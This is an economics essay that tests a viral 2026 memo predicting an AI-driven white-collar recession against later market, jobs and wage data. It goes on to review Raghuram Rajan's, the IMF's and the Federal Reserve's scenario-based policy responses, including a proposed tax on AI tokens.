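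History is less reassuring than the example of the bank tellers suggests. In the early industrial revolution, British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described it at the time. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the episode with Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, who had mostly sided with the memo's critics but thought the episode might lend Citrini some support.

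The British pause in wage growth supports the scenario's claim about pay. New technology can enrich a country for two generations before most workers see much of the gain, and the eventual rise in wages comes too late for someone who is 45 when the pause begins. But the pause counts against the scenario's claim about demand. British output kept growing for those sixty years because the owners of mills and mines put their profits into more mills, mines and eventually railways. Output also outgrew pay by only about 0.4 percentage points a year, compared with 4.9 in the memo.

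Allen told Armstrong that he thought a new pause had begun in Britain and America in the early 1970s. That matches the memo's own figures, in which the labour share starts to fall in 1974. If he is right, Americans have already lived through fifty years of something like Ghost GDP, with several recessions but no endless spiral.

### Which links hold

According to Flight, a lasting slump in demand would occur only if AI adoption sped up sharply, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing, investment absorbed almost none of the savings and computing power grew without limit.

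He asks for too much in one respect, because the scenario does not need AI to replace anywhere near all labour. For unemployment to rise from 4.3 to 10.2 percent, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work. That is roughly one in eight white-collar jobs, if such jobs are half of the total as Citrini says. Unemployment rose about as far between 2007 and 2009. More than 10 million people would lose their old jobs, because a product manager who now drives for Uber does not count as unemployed.

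The early steps in the scenario require no extreme assumptions. Software suppliers can lose their power to raise prices, middlemen can lose their margins, and lenders to both can lose money. Income can shift from workers to owners, which can reduce consumer spending. But the memo's crash also requires companies to reorganise within two years, savings to go uninvested while interest rates are still well above zero, and Congress to do nothing during a crisis.

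Those assumptions also undermine one another. The faster companies replace people, the more they bid up the price of computing, and the sooner unemployment becomes too serious for politicians to ignore. A slower version of the scenario avoids both problems, but it gives workers, lenders and investment time to adjust, which makes it more like Britain's industrialization around 1820 than the financial crisis of 2008.

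## Has anything since February 2026 borne the fear out?

By early December 2026, much of the boom in Citrini's memo had happened, but the job losses had not. The S&P 500 reached a record in October, and ServiceNow's shares plunged after its third-quarter results, as they do in the memo. But unemployment was lower than in February, employers were advertising more office jobs, and bond yields had risen instead of falling. The memo dates its recession and market crash to 2027, so nobody can check those yet.

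### The events the memo dated to 2026

The market figures below come from two Xinhua reports, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) and, for the day before, *U.S. stocks close higher despite surging Treasury yields* (2026). The job openings figure comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The ServiceNow details come from two EconoTimes articles, *ServiceNow Shares Fall 26.95% as Hagens Berman Probes cRPO Disclosures* (2026) and *ServiceNow Stock Falls $2.88 to Close at $99.37 on NYSE* (2026), and from a Chinese news summary, TMTPost (钛媒体), *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%*. The wage figure comes from Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), and the productivity figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

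| In the memo | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 by October | It closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October | Xinhua |
| The Nasdaq passes 30,000 | The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,599.79 the same day | Xinhua |
| Job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15 percent fewer than a year before | 7.739 million in October, the most since May 2024 | EconoTimes |
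| Growth in ServiceNow's new contracts slows from 23 to 14 percent | Growth in revenue under contract was 21 percent, with 18.5 percent forecast for the next quarter | EconoTimes |
| ServiceNow cuts 15 percent of its staff | The summary of its results mentions no job cut | TMTPost |
| ServiceNow's shares fall 18 percent | They fell 26.95 percent on 29 October | EconoTimes |
| The ten-year yield starts to fall from 4.3 percent, reaching 3.2 percent after four months | 5.31 percent on 5 October, the highest close since April 2002 | Xinhua |
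| Output per hour grows at rates last seen in the 1950s | It grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Real wages fall for most of the year | Hourly pay rose 3 percent in a year and prices 3.7 percent | Rainey |

The memo came closest on the S&P 500, which was 2.3 percent short of 8,000. This is weak evidence for the rest of the story. Many investors who thought the memo absurd would also have expected the index's 13 percent gain since 20 February. In the memo, shares rise because companies lay people off and their profits grow. Xinhua attributes the actual rise to demand for AI equipment, and quotes the head of the chip maker AMD as saying that demand for computing power exceeds supply. Flight had argued that such a shortage would slow the replacement of office workers.

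The memo was furthest off on job openings. In its scenario, white-collar openings collapse while those for builders and nurses hold up. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose from a low of 4.0 percent of all jobs in December 2025 to 4.6 percent by October 2026. In October alone, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Total openings rose by only 214,000, so openings in all other industries combined fell.

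Advertised jobs are not always filled, however. Companies hired 104,000 fewer people in October than in September, and the hiring rate was a low 3.4 percent, which fits the memo's description of hiring as "anemic all year". Layoffs were also rare, at a rate of 1 percent, close to the lowest on record. With about 170 million people in the labour force and 4.1 percent of them unemployed, there were roughly 0.9 unemployed people for each opening, compared with 1.7 in the memo.

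In Citrini's scenario, bond investors foresee weak consumer spending and push yields down. Actual investors were facing 3.7 percent inflation and oil at about $100 a barrel. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, and most observers expected another quarter-point increase on 9 December, to about 4.1 percent, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). To match the memo, yields would have to fall about two points from their October level, to 3.2 percent, by early 2027. High rates and rising prices look more like the early boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model, when companies invest heavily and demand is strong. High rates also give the central bank more room to cut if a slump comes.

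### ServiceNow's bad October

ServiceNow published its results on 28 October. Revenue was 20.5 percent higher than a year earlier and slightly above analysts' estimates, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). The next day the shares fell from $150.13 to $109.67.

Investors reacted mainly to ServiceNow's forecast that growth in the revenue customers had already committed to pay over the following twelve months would slow from 21 to 18.5 percent in the fourth quarter. Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) reported that in January the company had forecast almost 23 percent for the first quarter. The memo uses a different measure, growth in the value of new contracts, which is more volatile because it excludes existing ones. A drop from 23 to 14 percent in that measure would therefore be less severe than it sounds beside ServiceNow's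 numbers.

Citrini therefore named the right company, the right month and roughly the right kind of news. This match is less impressive than it looks, because ServiceNow publishes results every October and had already lost a tenth of its value in January after a good report. The memo's explanation, that customers who lay off staff also cancel licences, is unconfirmed. TMTPost attributes the disappointing profit to lower interest income and the debt ServiceNow took on to buy the security company Armis. ServiceNow also raised its target for new AI contracts in 2026 to $1.7 billion, so some customers were buying AI from it, not just using AI to avoid it.

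Slower growth could mean that customers are employing fewer people, building their own software, choosing a competitor or putting off decisions. Investors could tell these apart only if ServiceNow published how many licences its existing customers renew and why the others leave. Investors evidently thought the problem went beyond ServiceNow. Salesforce fell 6 percent and Workday 5 percent on the same news, according to Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*.

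A rough way to weigh such mixed results is to ask how much more likely each would be if the scenario were on course:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the scenario is on course ÷ chance if it is not)

Van Geelen's lower estimate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose ServiceNow's plunge was twice as likely if the memo was right as if it was wrong, and rising openings for office jobs were a fifth as likely. The plunge then raises the odds to 2 to 9, and the job openings lower them to 2 to 45, or about 4 percent. Both ratios are guesses, but a reader would have to consider the plunge strong evidence for the memo, or the job openings very weak evidence against it, to end up more worried than in February.

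### More output, few layoffs and a smaller share for workers

American unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November, the lowest since January 2025. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell because 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year, as Rainey reports. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, pointed out that with almost no net immigration the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes him putting recent job growth at an average of 47,000 a month.

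Some displaced office workers may have stopped looking for work, and the unemployment rate would not include them. But even if all of the missing million were such people, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent. Financial companies, which employ mostly office workers, cut 5,000 of their roughly 9 million jobs in November, while hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000. Low unemployment does not contradict the memo, because in its scenario unemployment also stays low through 2026.

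The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, helped by AI investment and consumer spending, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Productivity grew 2.1 percent, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Workers nevertheless received a shrinking share of what the economy produced. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) says that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

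The gap between this 49.6 percent and the memo's 56 percent doesn't show that two thirds of the memo's ten-point fall has already happened, because the two figures are calculated differently. The memo's figure appears to cover only businesses outside farming, and it counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay. The newer figure counts only employees' pay, but divides it by the income of the whole economy, including government and housing, and housing produces a lot of income while employing hardly anyone. Suppose an economy has a total income of $100, of which businesses generate $75. They pay employees $38, and another $3.50 of self-employed earnings counts as pay. The remaining $25 comes from government, charities and housing, which together pay their employees $11. The labour share is then 55 percent by the first method (41.5/75) and 49 percent by the second (49/100).

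Only a change in the same measure over time says anything about Ghost GDP. The latest wage, price and productivity figures give a rough idea of the pace:

change in labour share ≈ growth of hourly pay − inflation − growth of output per hour

3.0 − 3.7 − 2.1 = −2.8 percent a year

That is more than half of the 4.9 percent a year that the memo requires. The estimate is crude because it leaves out benefits and uses consumer prices, which can rise faster than the prices of what American companies sell. Expensive oil and pay that failed to keep up with prices would also give the same result, even if AI had replaced no one.

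The memo's spiral needs mass layoffs, a leap in output per hour and consumers who have stopped spending, and none of the three had appeared. But the figures don't fully support the memo's critics either. Yared, the White House economist, said that successful AI would raise production, incomes and spending together. Production and spending did rise, but an hour's pay bought less than it had a year before. Albrecht's argument that data centres would keep demand up has fit the figures best so far, although it also means that growth now depends partly on companies continuing to build them.

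### Do companies that gain from agents hire less?

National averages could hide early displacement in the companies best placed to use AI agents. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) looked for it using records from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They counted the tokens in responses that ended with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or search a database. This use rose from 1.8 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to 371 trillion a year later, about 200 times as many. OpenRouter's customers are unusually keen on AI, but such growth shows that Flight could learn little from a survey of how many people use AI each day.

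For each company, they then estimated how its shares responded to weekly growth in agent use, over the previous 26 weeks:

share's return = α + β × growth in agent use + γ × market's return

Shares in a company with a high β tend to rise when people use agents more. The last step was to compare each company's β with the number of jobs it advertised afterwards, using 34.8 million advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. Companies with a β one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) had 2.11 percent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower growth over nine.

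Share prices and hiring might both respond to something else, such as weak prospects for a company's business. As a second test, the study fixed each company's β just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, on 29 September 2025. Companies with high and low β had advertised jobs at similar rates until then. Over the next six months, growth was 4.73 percent lower for each standard deviation of β, and over nine months it was 4.33 percent lower.

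This is the best evidence so far for the first step in the memo, in which companies do well out of AI and hire fewer people. It gives less support to the later steps. The study compares companies with one another, so it cannot show that total hiring fell, and total openings rose. The effect was no larger nine months after the release than six months after it, whereas a spiral should keep growing. The reduction was also concentrated in junior jobs, with no significant effect on senior ones, but Citrini's recession depends on high earners cutting their spending. Fewer openings for beginners would hurt them badly but reduce consumer spending much less, and advertised wages did not fall.

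Some details are puzzling. The gap in advertisements opened in October 2025, when agents' share of OpenRouter's traffic had risen only from 8.5 to 10.3 percent. Companies may have stopped hiring in anticipation, or the release may have coincided with something else. In the tests that did not rely on the release, the largest effect was in the health industry, where hiring should hold up according to the memo.

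### Shopping agents arrive

Citrini expected AI agents that shop without being asked to become common in early 2027, and the products came slightly sooner. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse, send email and buy things on their own initiative, using accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's competing agent, Muse, in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

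Even the memo's figure of 400,000 tokens a day for the median American looks less strange than it did in February. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues found that an average request to an agent used about 48,000 tokens, so 400,000 would be about eight requests a day. If every American used that much, the total would be about 4 quadrillion tokens a month, compared with the estimated 5 to 7 quadrillion a month that the whole world was using by May.

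Nobody appears to have measured any effect of these agents on card networks or delivery companies, and a large one would be surprising at this stage. If Americans spend $10 trillion a year by card, agents would have to shift $250 billion of that to other ways of paying to slow the growth of card spending by 2.5 percentage points, as in the memo's fictional Mastercard report. That is $25,000 for each of 10 million users, many of whom may have opened an account and bought nothing.

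How the agents work matters more than how many there are. An agent that orders dinner through its user's DoorDash account still pays DoorDash's fee, usually with the card saved there. For the memo to come true, agents would have to look beyond the connected accounts for cheaper delivery apps that restaurants and drivers already use, and pay in stablecoins that those apps accept. If people connect only the services they already use, agents could even strengthen the habits that Citrini expects them to destroy.

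### What later share prices can show about February

The S&P 500 stood at about 7,400 on 17 November, 7 percent above its close on the Friday before the memo. ServiceNow's shares had fallen 38 percent since its October results, according to *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* (Phillips, 2026), while the index had lost about 4 percent over the same three weeks. Neither the index's gain since February nor ServiceNow's fall proves whether the February sellers panicked or were right.

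Neither conclusion follows. An investor who sold because she now thought a crash was 4 percent likely, rather than impossible, still saw a 96 percent chance of no crash. She would have predicted a good year for shares, and she might sell again in the same circumstances, just as people do not regret buying fire insurance when their house does not burn down.

A lasting loss is just as hard to interpret, because many things happen to a company in nine months. For example, rising bond yields affected nearly all companies. If higher yields lead investors to demand a return of 11 percent instead of 10, the growing software company in the earlier example drops from $100 to $80 a share (4/0.05 instead of 4/0.04), while the company with steady profits drops only to about $91. Software shares could therefore have done much worse than the index since February even if investors had stopped worrying about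 AI. Other causes could also explain losses at American Express, Mastercard and DoorDash, the companies whose shares the memo most plausibly moved. A low price for American Express in December might reflect a lasting fear of AI agents, but it might also reflect higher borrowing costs or more customers who cannot repay.

Looking only at companies in the memo would make it seem more prophetic than it was. IBM, which it never mentions, fell 25 percent in a day in July, its worst fall since 1987, according to a headline in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). The newspaper also covered ServiceNow's plunge in *SERVICENOW股价大跌22%* (2026). A fair test would compare each named company with similar ones that Citrini left out, using changes in analysts' profit forecasts as well as share prices. If American Express had lagged other lenders while its forecasts held up, investors would probably still be worried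 about its long-term prospects, whereas falling forecasts would have given them a more ordinary reason to sell.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found a wider pattern in how investors treat companies that AI might help or harm. It used OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026 to build a weekly index of AI use from the growth in tokens, spending and active users, then sorted companies into fifths by how closely their shares moved with the index. The top fifth went on to beat the bottom fifth by 0.604 percent a week, or 0.53 percent after adjustment for the usual factors. Leaving out weeks in which a leading AI company released a new model reduced the unadjusted gap to 0.343 percent, so investors were not reacting only to announcements.

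A gap of 0.6 percent a week is more than 30 percent a year, far above the 6 or 7 percent Shen found for news about AI policy. It seems much too large to be an ordinary reward for risk. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski say investors may instead have kept revising their views about whose profits AI would raise or displace. They also warn that the sample covers an early and fast-moving period and overrepresents software developers. The sample includes only about ten weeks after the memo, so it cannot show whether Citrini changed anything.

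The study also found a link between companies' exposure to AI use and the kinds of work people do in their industries. Occupations built on analysis had lower exposure, as one would expect from the memo. Occupations built on communication and persuasion had higher exposure, although Citrini calls much of what passes for human relationships "friction with a friendly face". These are judgements about employers, not workers, so shares in a company with a large sales force might rise because AI helps its staff sell more, or because investors expect the company to need fewer salespeople.

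## What did Raghuram Rajan ask policymakers to do?

In March 2026, Raghuram Rajan argued that governments should not wait to find out whether the recession in Citrini's memo was coming. By December, nobody could yet say. Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 2003 to 2006 and governor of India's central bank from 2013 to 2016. He replied to the memo in a short commentary in Chicago Booth Review, *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, with a contribution from Akhil Rajan, a law student at Yale.

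### Too pessimistic, and not pessimistic enough

Rajan thinks the memo's timeline is too pessimistic. Outside a few industries such as software, he expects inertia and practical obstacles to slow companies down. He notes that machines could connect telephone calls in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. That date is weak evidence of when most operators lost their jobs, since a technology can eliminate nine jobs in ten within a few years and leave the rest for half a century. The memo's unemployment rate would require losing only about one white-collar job in eight.

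Rajan also argues that customers want reliable service, which depends on a company's procedures as well as its tools, so an established company can keep its customers even if its technology is older. He expects some of the new businesses that cheap AI makes possible to need workers, just as the internet created work for influencers.

But Rajan also thinks the memo isn't pessimistic enough in some ways. He says the outcome depends on how good AI gets and how quickly, how fast companies adopt it, who profits, and how society reacts. Citrini worked out one combination, and Rajan thinks some of the others are extreme too.

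### Expensive AI or cheap AI

He then describes two futures that differ mainly in who profits. In one, a few companies (he mentions Anthropic and Meta) build AI that rivals cannot match and charge high prices for it. The profits go to their shareholders and their few employees. Client companies accept these prices because the AI lets them dismiss office workers. Those workers find few similar jobs and end up competing for work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which pushes down wages in those jobs. Plumbers, masons and machinists are safe for longer, until office workers retrain or robots improve.

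In the other future, ChatGPT, Gemini and their competitors are so alike that none of them can charge much. Huge numbers of office workers may still lose their jobs. But the companies that use AI spend little on it, so they can cut prices, sell more and create jobs elsewhere. Cheaper goods also help unemployed people's savings last longer.

Suppose a company spends $200 on labour for each product it makes, and AI can do half of this work at a running cost of $10. A dominant AI provider might charge $90 for that work. The company's cost then falls to $190, so it can cut its price by 5 percent, and the provider makes a profit of $80. If competition forces the charge down to $10, the company's cost falls to $110, and it can cut its price by 45 percent. In both cases, workers lose $100 of pay for each product.

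The number of jobs at the company is

jobs = products sold × labour needed for each product

AI has halved the labour in each product, so sales must double to keep everyone employed. Customers might buy twice as much after a 45 percent price cut, but they are unlikely to after a 5 percent cut. If they buy the same amount, they have money left over to spend on other things, and that spending creates jobs in other industries.

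Rajan does not discuss a difficulty that follows from the same numbers. A company has no reason to replace a worker who does a task for $80 with AI that costs $90, but it does have a reason if the AI costs $10. Cheap AI should therefore destroy office jobs faster than expensive AI, and new jobs would have to appear faster too.

The right policy also depends on whether a few companies dominate AI. If they do, Rajan says governments could regulate AI prices or refuse to protect the companies from competitors who copy their models. Governments could also tax the companies, their employees and their shareholders to compensate people who lose out. He expects the companies to lobby hard against this and to warn that clumsy regulation would help geopolitical rivals, which he considers partly correct. But he thinks widespread hardship would keep pressure on politicians to act. If AI companies compete,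 their customers already receive most of the gains, and governments mainly have to help people who lost their jobs.

### Why Rajan expects competition

Rajan thinks the competitive future is more likely. In March he cited only "current trends", but two months later he explained his reasoning in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania* (Rajan, 2026). He points out that no AI model had gained a lasting advantage. AI companies were spending heavily because they believed the first model able to improve itself would dominate the market. Rajan doubts this, because competitors could catch up, if necessary by hiring away the leader's key employees. He expects large profits only if the companies find distinct groups of customers, merge or collude.

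Economists at an IMF workshop in December 2025 were more worried about concentration. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the cost of chips and data keeps new competitors out and concentrates power in a few companies. Both views could be right, since three or four companies are enough for a price war if customers can switch easily. Workshop participants also heard that the price of using some leading models had dropped by more than 99 percent. This fits Rajan's view but doesn't prove it, because a monopolist also tends to cut its price when its costs fall.

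The competitive future is better for workers but worse for the AI companies' lenders. These companies and the data centres they rely on carry heavy debts. If competition keeps prices low, they may never earn enough to repay them. If one company comes close to a monopoly, Rajan expects governments to cut into its profits, and he asks whether a financial crisis would follow. In his version, the crisis could start with the AI companies themselves, whereas in the memo it starts with software companies that AI has undermined.

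### The hard part for governments

Rajan, the IMF's former chief economist, does not claim to have a solution. Taxing excess profits from AI would require someone to identify them, but company accounts do not distinguish profits due to AI from those due to good management or luck.

Identifying the people who need help is just as hard. Rajan asks how an official could tell whether someone lost a job because of AI, bad business or incompetence. If the memo's displacement spiral were real, the question might have no answer. If a restaurant dismissed a waiter because programmers laid off due to AI had stopped eating there, both AI and bad business would be to blame. Rajan adds that governments have already struggled to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade.

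Governments could avoid the question by paying generous benefits to everyone who is out of work, and Rajan expects public pressure for this. But many jobs would still need people. Suppose unemployment benefit is $2,000 a month and a café offers $2,300. If the benefit rises to $2,500, the café has to offer more than that to attract anyone, and it may decide not to hire at all. Rajan describes such benefits as a first step towards a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. However, people would keep a basic income after they found a job, so it would raise the café's wage much less, though it would cost far more.

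Rajan asks governments to "map out the possible scenarios and start preparing for them". He also suggests improving the safety net "somewhat" and encouraging companies to create jobs and retrain people. In the commentary, he doesn't specify a tax rate, budget or deadline, or assign the work to any institution. The best outcome he hopes for is a "Goldilocks scenario", in which AI spreads slowly enough for workers to learn to use it, and there is enough competition among AI companies that the public shares the gains.

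### How to map four futures

Scenario planning means preparing for several distinct futures instead of relying on one forecast. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners prepared managers for a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 embargo.

Planners begin with a decision they have to make and list what could affect its results. They set aside whatever looks the same in every future, such as the ageing of the population. They then choose two of the remaining uncertainties that matter a lot and can vary independently. Two possible outcomes for each give four futures. They describe each future, test every policy against all four, and agree on signs that would show which one is developing.

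Rajan names speed of adoption and market concentration among the things that matter most. Combining them gives this map:

| | AI companies compete | A few AI companies dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Prices fall gradually and workers have time to retrain, but AI companies may struggle to repay their debts | Few people lose their jobs at first, while profits and political influence build up in a handful of companies |
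| Fast adoption | Many office workers lose their jobs, prices fall, and people with large debts suffer most | Many office workers lose their jobs, prices hardly fall, and large profits are available to tax |

A government could wait, prepare by collecting better data on layoffs and building a system that can pay displaced workers within weeks, or immediately introduce a large permanent benefit. The costs below are invented figures in billions of dollars, and include both public spending and the harm that each policy fails to prevent.

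| Policy | Slow, competitive | Slow, dominated | Fast, competitive | Fast, dominated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 200 | 300 | 160 |
| Prepare | 10 | 25 | 100 | 150 | 10 |
| Permanent benefit now | 100 | 110 | 110 | 140 | 100 |

Regret measures how much a policy costs compared with the best choice for the future that actually arrives:

regret = cost of the chosen policy − cost of the best policy in that future

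In the fast, dominated future, waiting costs 300 and the permanent benefit costs 140, so waiting has a regret of 160. Preparing costs at most 10 more than the best policy in any future, although it is the cheapest in only one of the four.

The government does not need a precise forecast either. If the two slow futures are equally likely, and so are the two fast ones, preparing costs an average of 7.5 more than waiting if adoption is slow and 125 less if it is fast. Preparing is therefore better on average whenever the chance of fast adoption is above about 6 percent (7.5/132.5). Van Geelen's estimate of 10 to 15 percent for his scenario would be enough to justify preparing. The threshold depends on these costs, so most of the effort should go into estimating them.

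In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) built a similar map for RAND, a research organisation. They ask whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or only cover their costs. They apply these questions to a future in which AI replaces all human labour and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. If monopolists own the AI, most of the lost wages turn into profits, but the government would have to roughly double corporate tax rates to collect as much from profits as it did from wages. Cheap AI could also reduce revenue, because prices and profits both fall.

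Rajan's kinder future could therefore leave the government short of money just when many people need help. In a later RAND summary, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) puts labour taxes at about two thirds of federal revenue and cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Scenario planning should find policies like reducing the government's dependence on wage taxes, which would help in every one of RAND's scenarios.

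### What the IMF and a Federal Reserve governor found

Some policymakers had started on this before Rajan asked. In December 2025 about 50 people, most of them IMF staff, spent a day discussing two scenarios in small groups. In both, AI can do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. In the "baseline" scenario, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and equipment slow adoption. In the "runaway" scenario, companies throughout the economy adopt AI quickly. The groups worked out what would happen over five years if policy did not change, then discussed what governments could do.

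According to Barhoumi and colleagues, the IMF experts who took part expected AI to raise output in both scenarios, and by more in the runaway one. In the baseline scenario, they expected young workers to suffer most, because licences, unions and political influence protect older ones. In the runaway scenario, they feared that people who lost their jobs would default on their loans and damage banks. So they took seriously the memo's path from layoffs to financial trouble, but they did not expect output to collapse. They could not say whether prices would rise or fall, since AI increases supply while unemployed people spend less.

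Their proposals included benefits that do not depend on employment history, higher taxes on individuals' income from capital, and better data on how much banks and funds have lent to AI companies. They also suggested that central banks might need to offer emergency loans to large non-bank lenders. Such loans would matter a great deal in the memo's scenario, where the crisis centres on private credit funds and life insurers. These conclusions are the participants' judgements, not estimates from a model, and the IMF gave neither scenario a probability.

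Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, presented three scenarios for AI in New York on 17 February 2026, five days before Citrini published its memo. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) describes gradual adoption, a "jobless boom" and a stall. With gradual adoption, some occupations disappear, but most workers retrain or find new jobs, and real wages rise. In the jobless boom, AI agents replace professionals, robots take over many factory and transport jobs, and a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable", although the economy produces far more.

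In a stall, AI stops improving, perhaps for lack of data, electricity or money. Barr thinks the main danger would then shift from jobs to finance, because companies would have borrowed to build data centres that nobody needs. He compares this with the railway bankruptcies of the 1890s and the excess of fibre-optic cable in the early 2000s.

Barr concluded that the research so far fitted gradual adoption best, without ruling out the others. AI had not noticeably changed total employment, but one study of payroll records found that fewer young people were working in exposed occupations such as software development. Far more companies using AI planned to retrain employees than to dismiss them. He also warned that central bankers may not be able to tell in time whether job losses come from an ordinary downturn, which lower interest rates can help with, or from a permanent change, which they cannot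 fix. Like Rajan three weeks later, he said that "now is the time" to consider how to respond.

The Federal Reserve has continued this work. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, set up a task force on AI and asked whether the benefits would go to workers, to consumers through lower prices or to the owners of capital, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). Rajan's two futures depend on the same question, which the task force had not answered as of November.

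### Where scenario planning goes wrong

People easily mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. Barr gave three scenarios and said the evidence favoured the mildest. The next day, Fortune published Lichtenberg's *AI doomsday where many workers are ‘essentially unemployable’ is totally possible* (2026). The article reported Barr's view of the evidence, but its headline was about the jobless boom, and it called all three scenarios "likely", which Barr had not. Rajan made a similar mistake with the memo when he called it a forecast and said it described the end of "most white-collar employment" by 2028, which goes far beyond what the memo describes.

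Detail also makes a scenario seem more likely, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Planners can reduce this risk by describing every scenario at the same length and by estimating probabilities for broad outcomes, such as unemployment above 10 percent, instead of whole stories. A scenario's name can have the same effect as detail. The IMF's experts called one of their two scenarios the baseline, even though they concluded that policymakers cannot assume any single "baseline" AI future.

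A set of scenarios can also leave out the future that arrives. Both of the IMF's scenarios assume rapid technical progress, so the exercise did not test the stall that Barr described. Its runaway scenario also combines fast adoption with a few dominant companies, so participants could not separate the effects of the two. Nobody examined fast adoption with strong competition, which is the future that Rajan's reasoning implies if he is wrong about the speed of adoption. That speed may itself affect competition, because if companies adopt AI so fast that chips run short, those that already own chips gain power over prices.

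Finally, a government that has prepared four scenarios can keep putting off decisions by saying it is waiting to see which one happens. It could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make it act. For example, it could pass a law that starts payments automatically if office employment falls by 5 percent within a year.

The US Census Bureau's survey of AI use shows why it matters which warning signs policymakers watch. Barr reported that about 30 percent of companies with more than 250 employees were using AI in December 2025. By May 2026 the share was 37 percent, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. This apparently fast adoption gives little warning of layoffs, because the survey counts any company that uses AI for even one business function.

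### From "science fiction" to a tax on tokens

Rajan's view of how quickly the memo's scenario could unfold has changed little since February. In the week of the market fall, he told Bloomberg Television that people should not get "overly wound up" about "science fiction" scenarios, as Business Today reported. He said the people who create technology adopt it fastest and fail to see how long everyone else takes. He accepted that AI threatened India's software exporters, but thought they could adapt. A consultant in India costs about a fifth as much as one in the West and can use the same AI tools.

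Rajan took the worst outcomes more seriously in March than in May, when he worried mainly about AI companies' debts. He also suggested in May that companies might be afraid of a political backlash if they dismissed redundant employees outside a recession. If he is right, companies could be putting off job cuts until the next downturn, which makes the low layoffs of autumn 2026 less reassuring than they look.

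By August Rajan was writing that job losses were coming, though nobody knew how fast or how many, and he made his first concrete proposal. His column *How corporations can mitigate AI job losses* (2026), published in the Oman Observer and elsewhere, proposes a tax on the AI tokens that companies use. American employers pay social security contributions for each worker but nothing comparable for AI, so the tax system favours replacing people. Rajan would start with a low rate and raise it with experience. He would also tax the use of foreign AI, which he admits is harder to track.

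Employers pay 7.65 percent of most wages toward Social Security and Medicare, so a worker who earns $100,000 costs the company $107,650. An AI system that did the same job for $104,000 would be cheaper, even though the worker costs less before tax. A 7.65 percent tax on the AI would raise its cost to about $112,000 and make the worker the cheaper choice. The AI agent in Citrini's memo, however, costs only $2,400 a year, and the same tax would add $184. A low token tax can correct decisions when the costs are close, but it would save few jobs if AI becomes nearly as cheap as Citrini imagined.

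The way a government charges the tax also matters. A fixed tax of ten cents per million tokens adds 1 percent to a price of $10. If the price falls by 99 percent, as it has for some models, the same tax doubles it. A tax set as a percentage of what companies pay for AI avoids this problem, but it misses companies that run a free model on their own computers.

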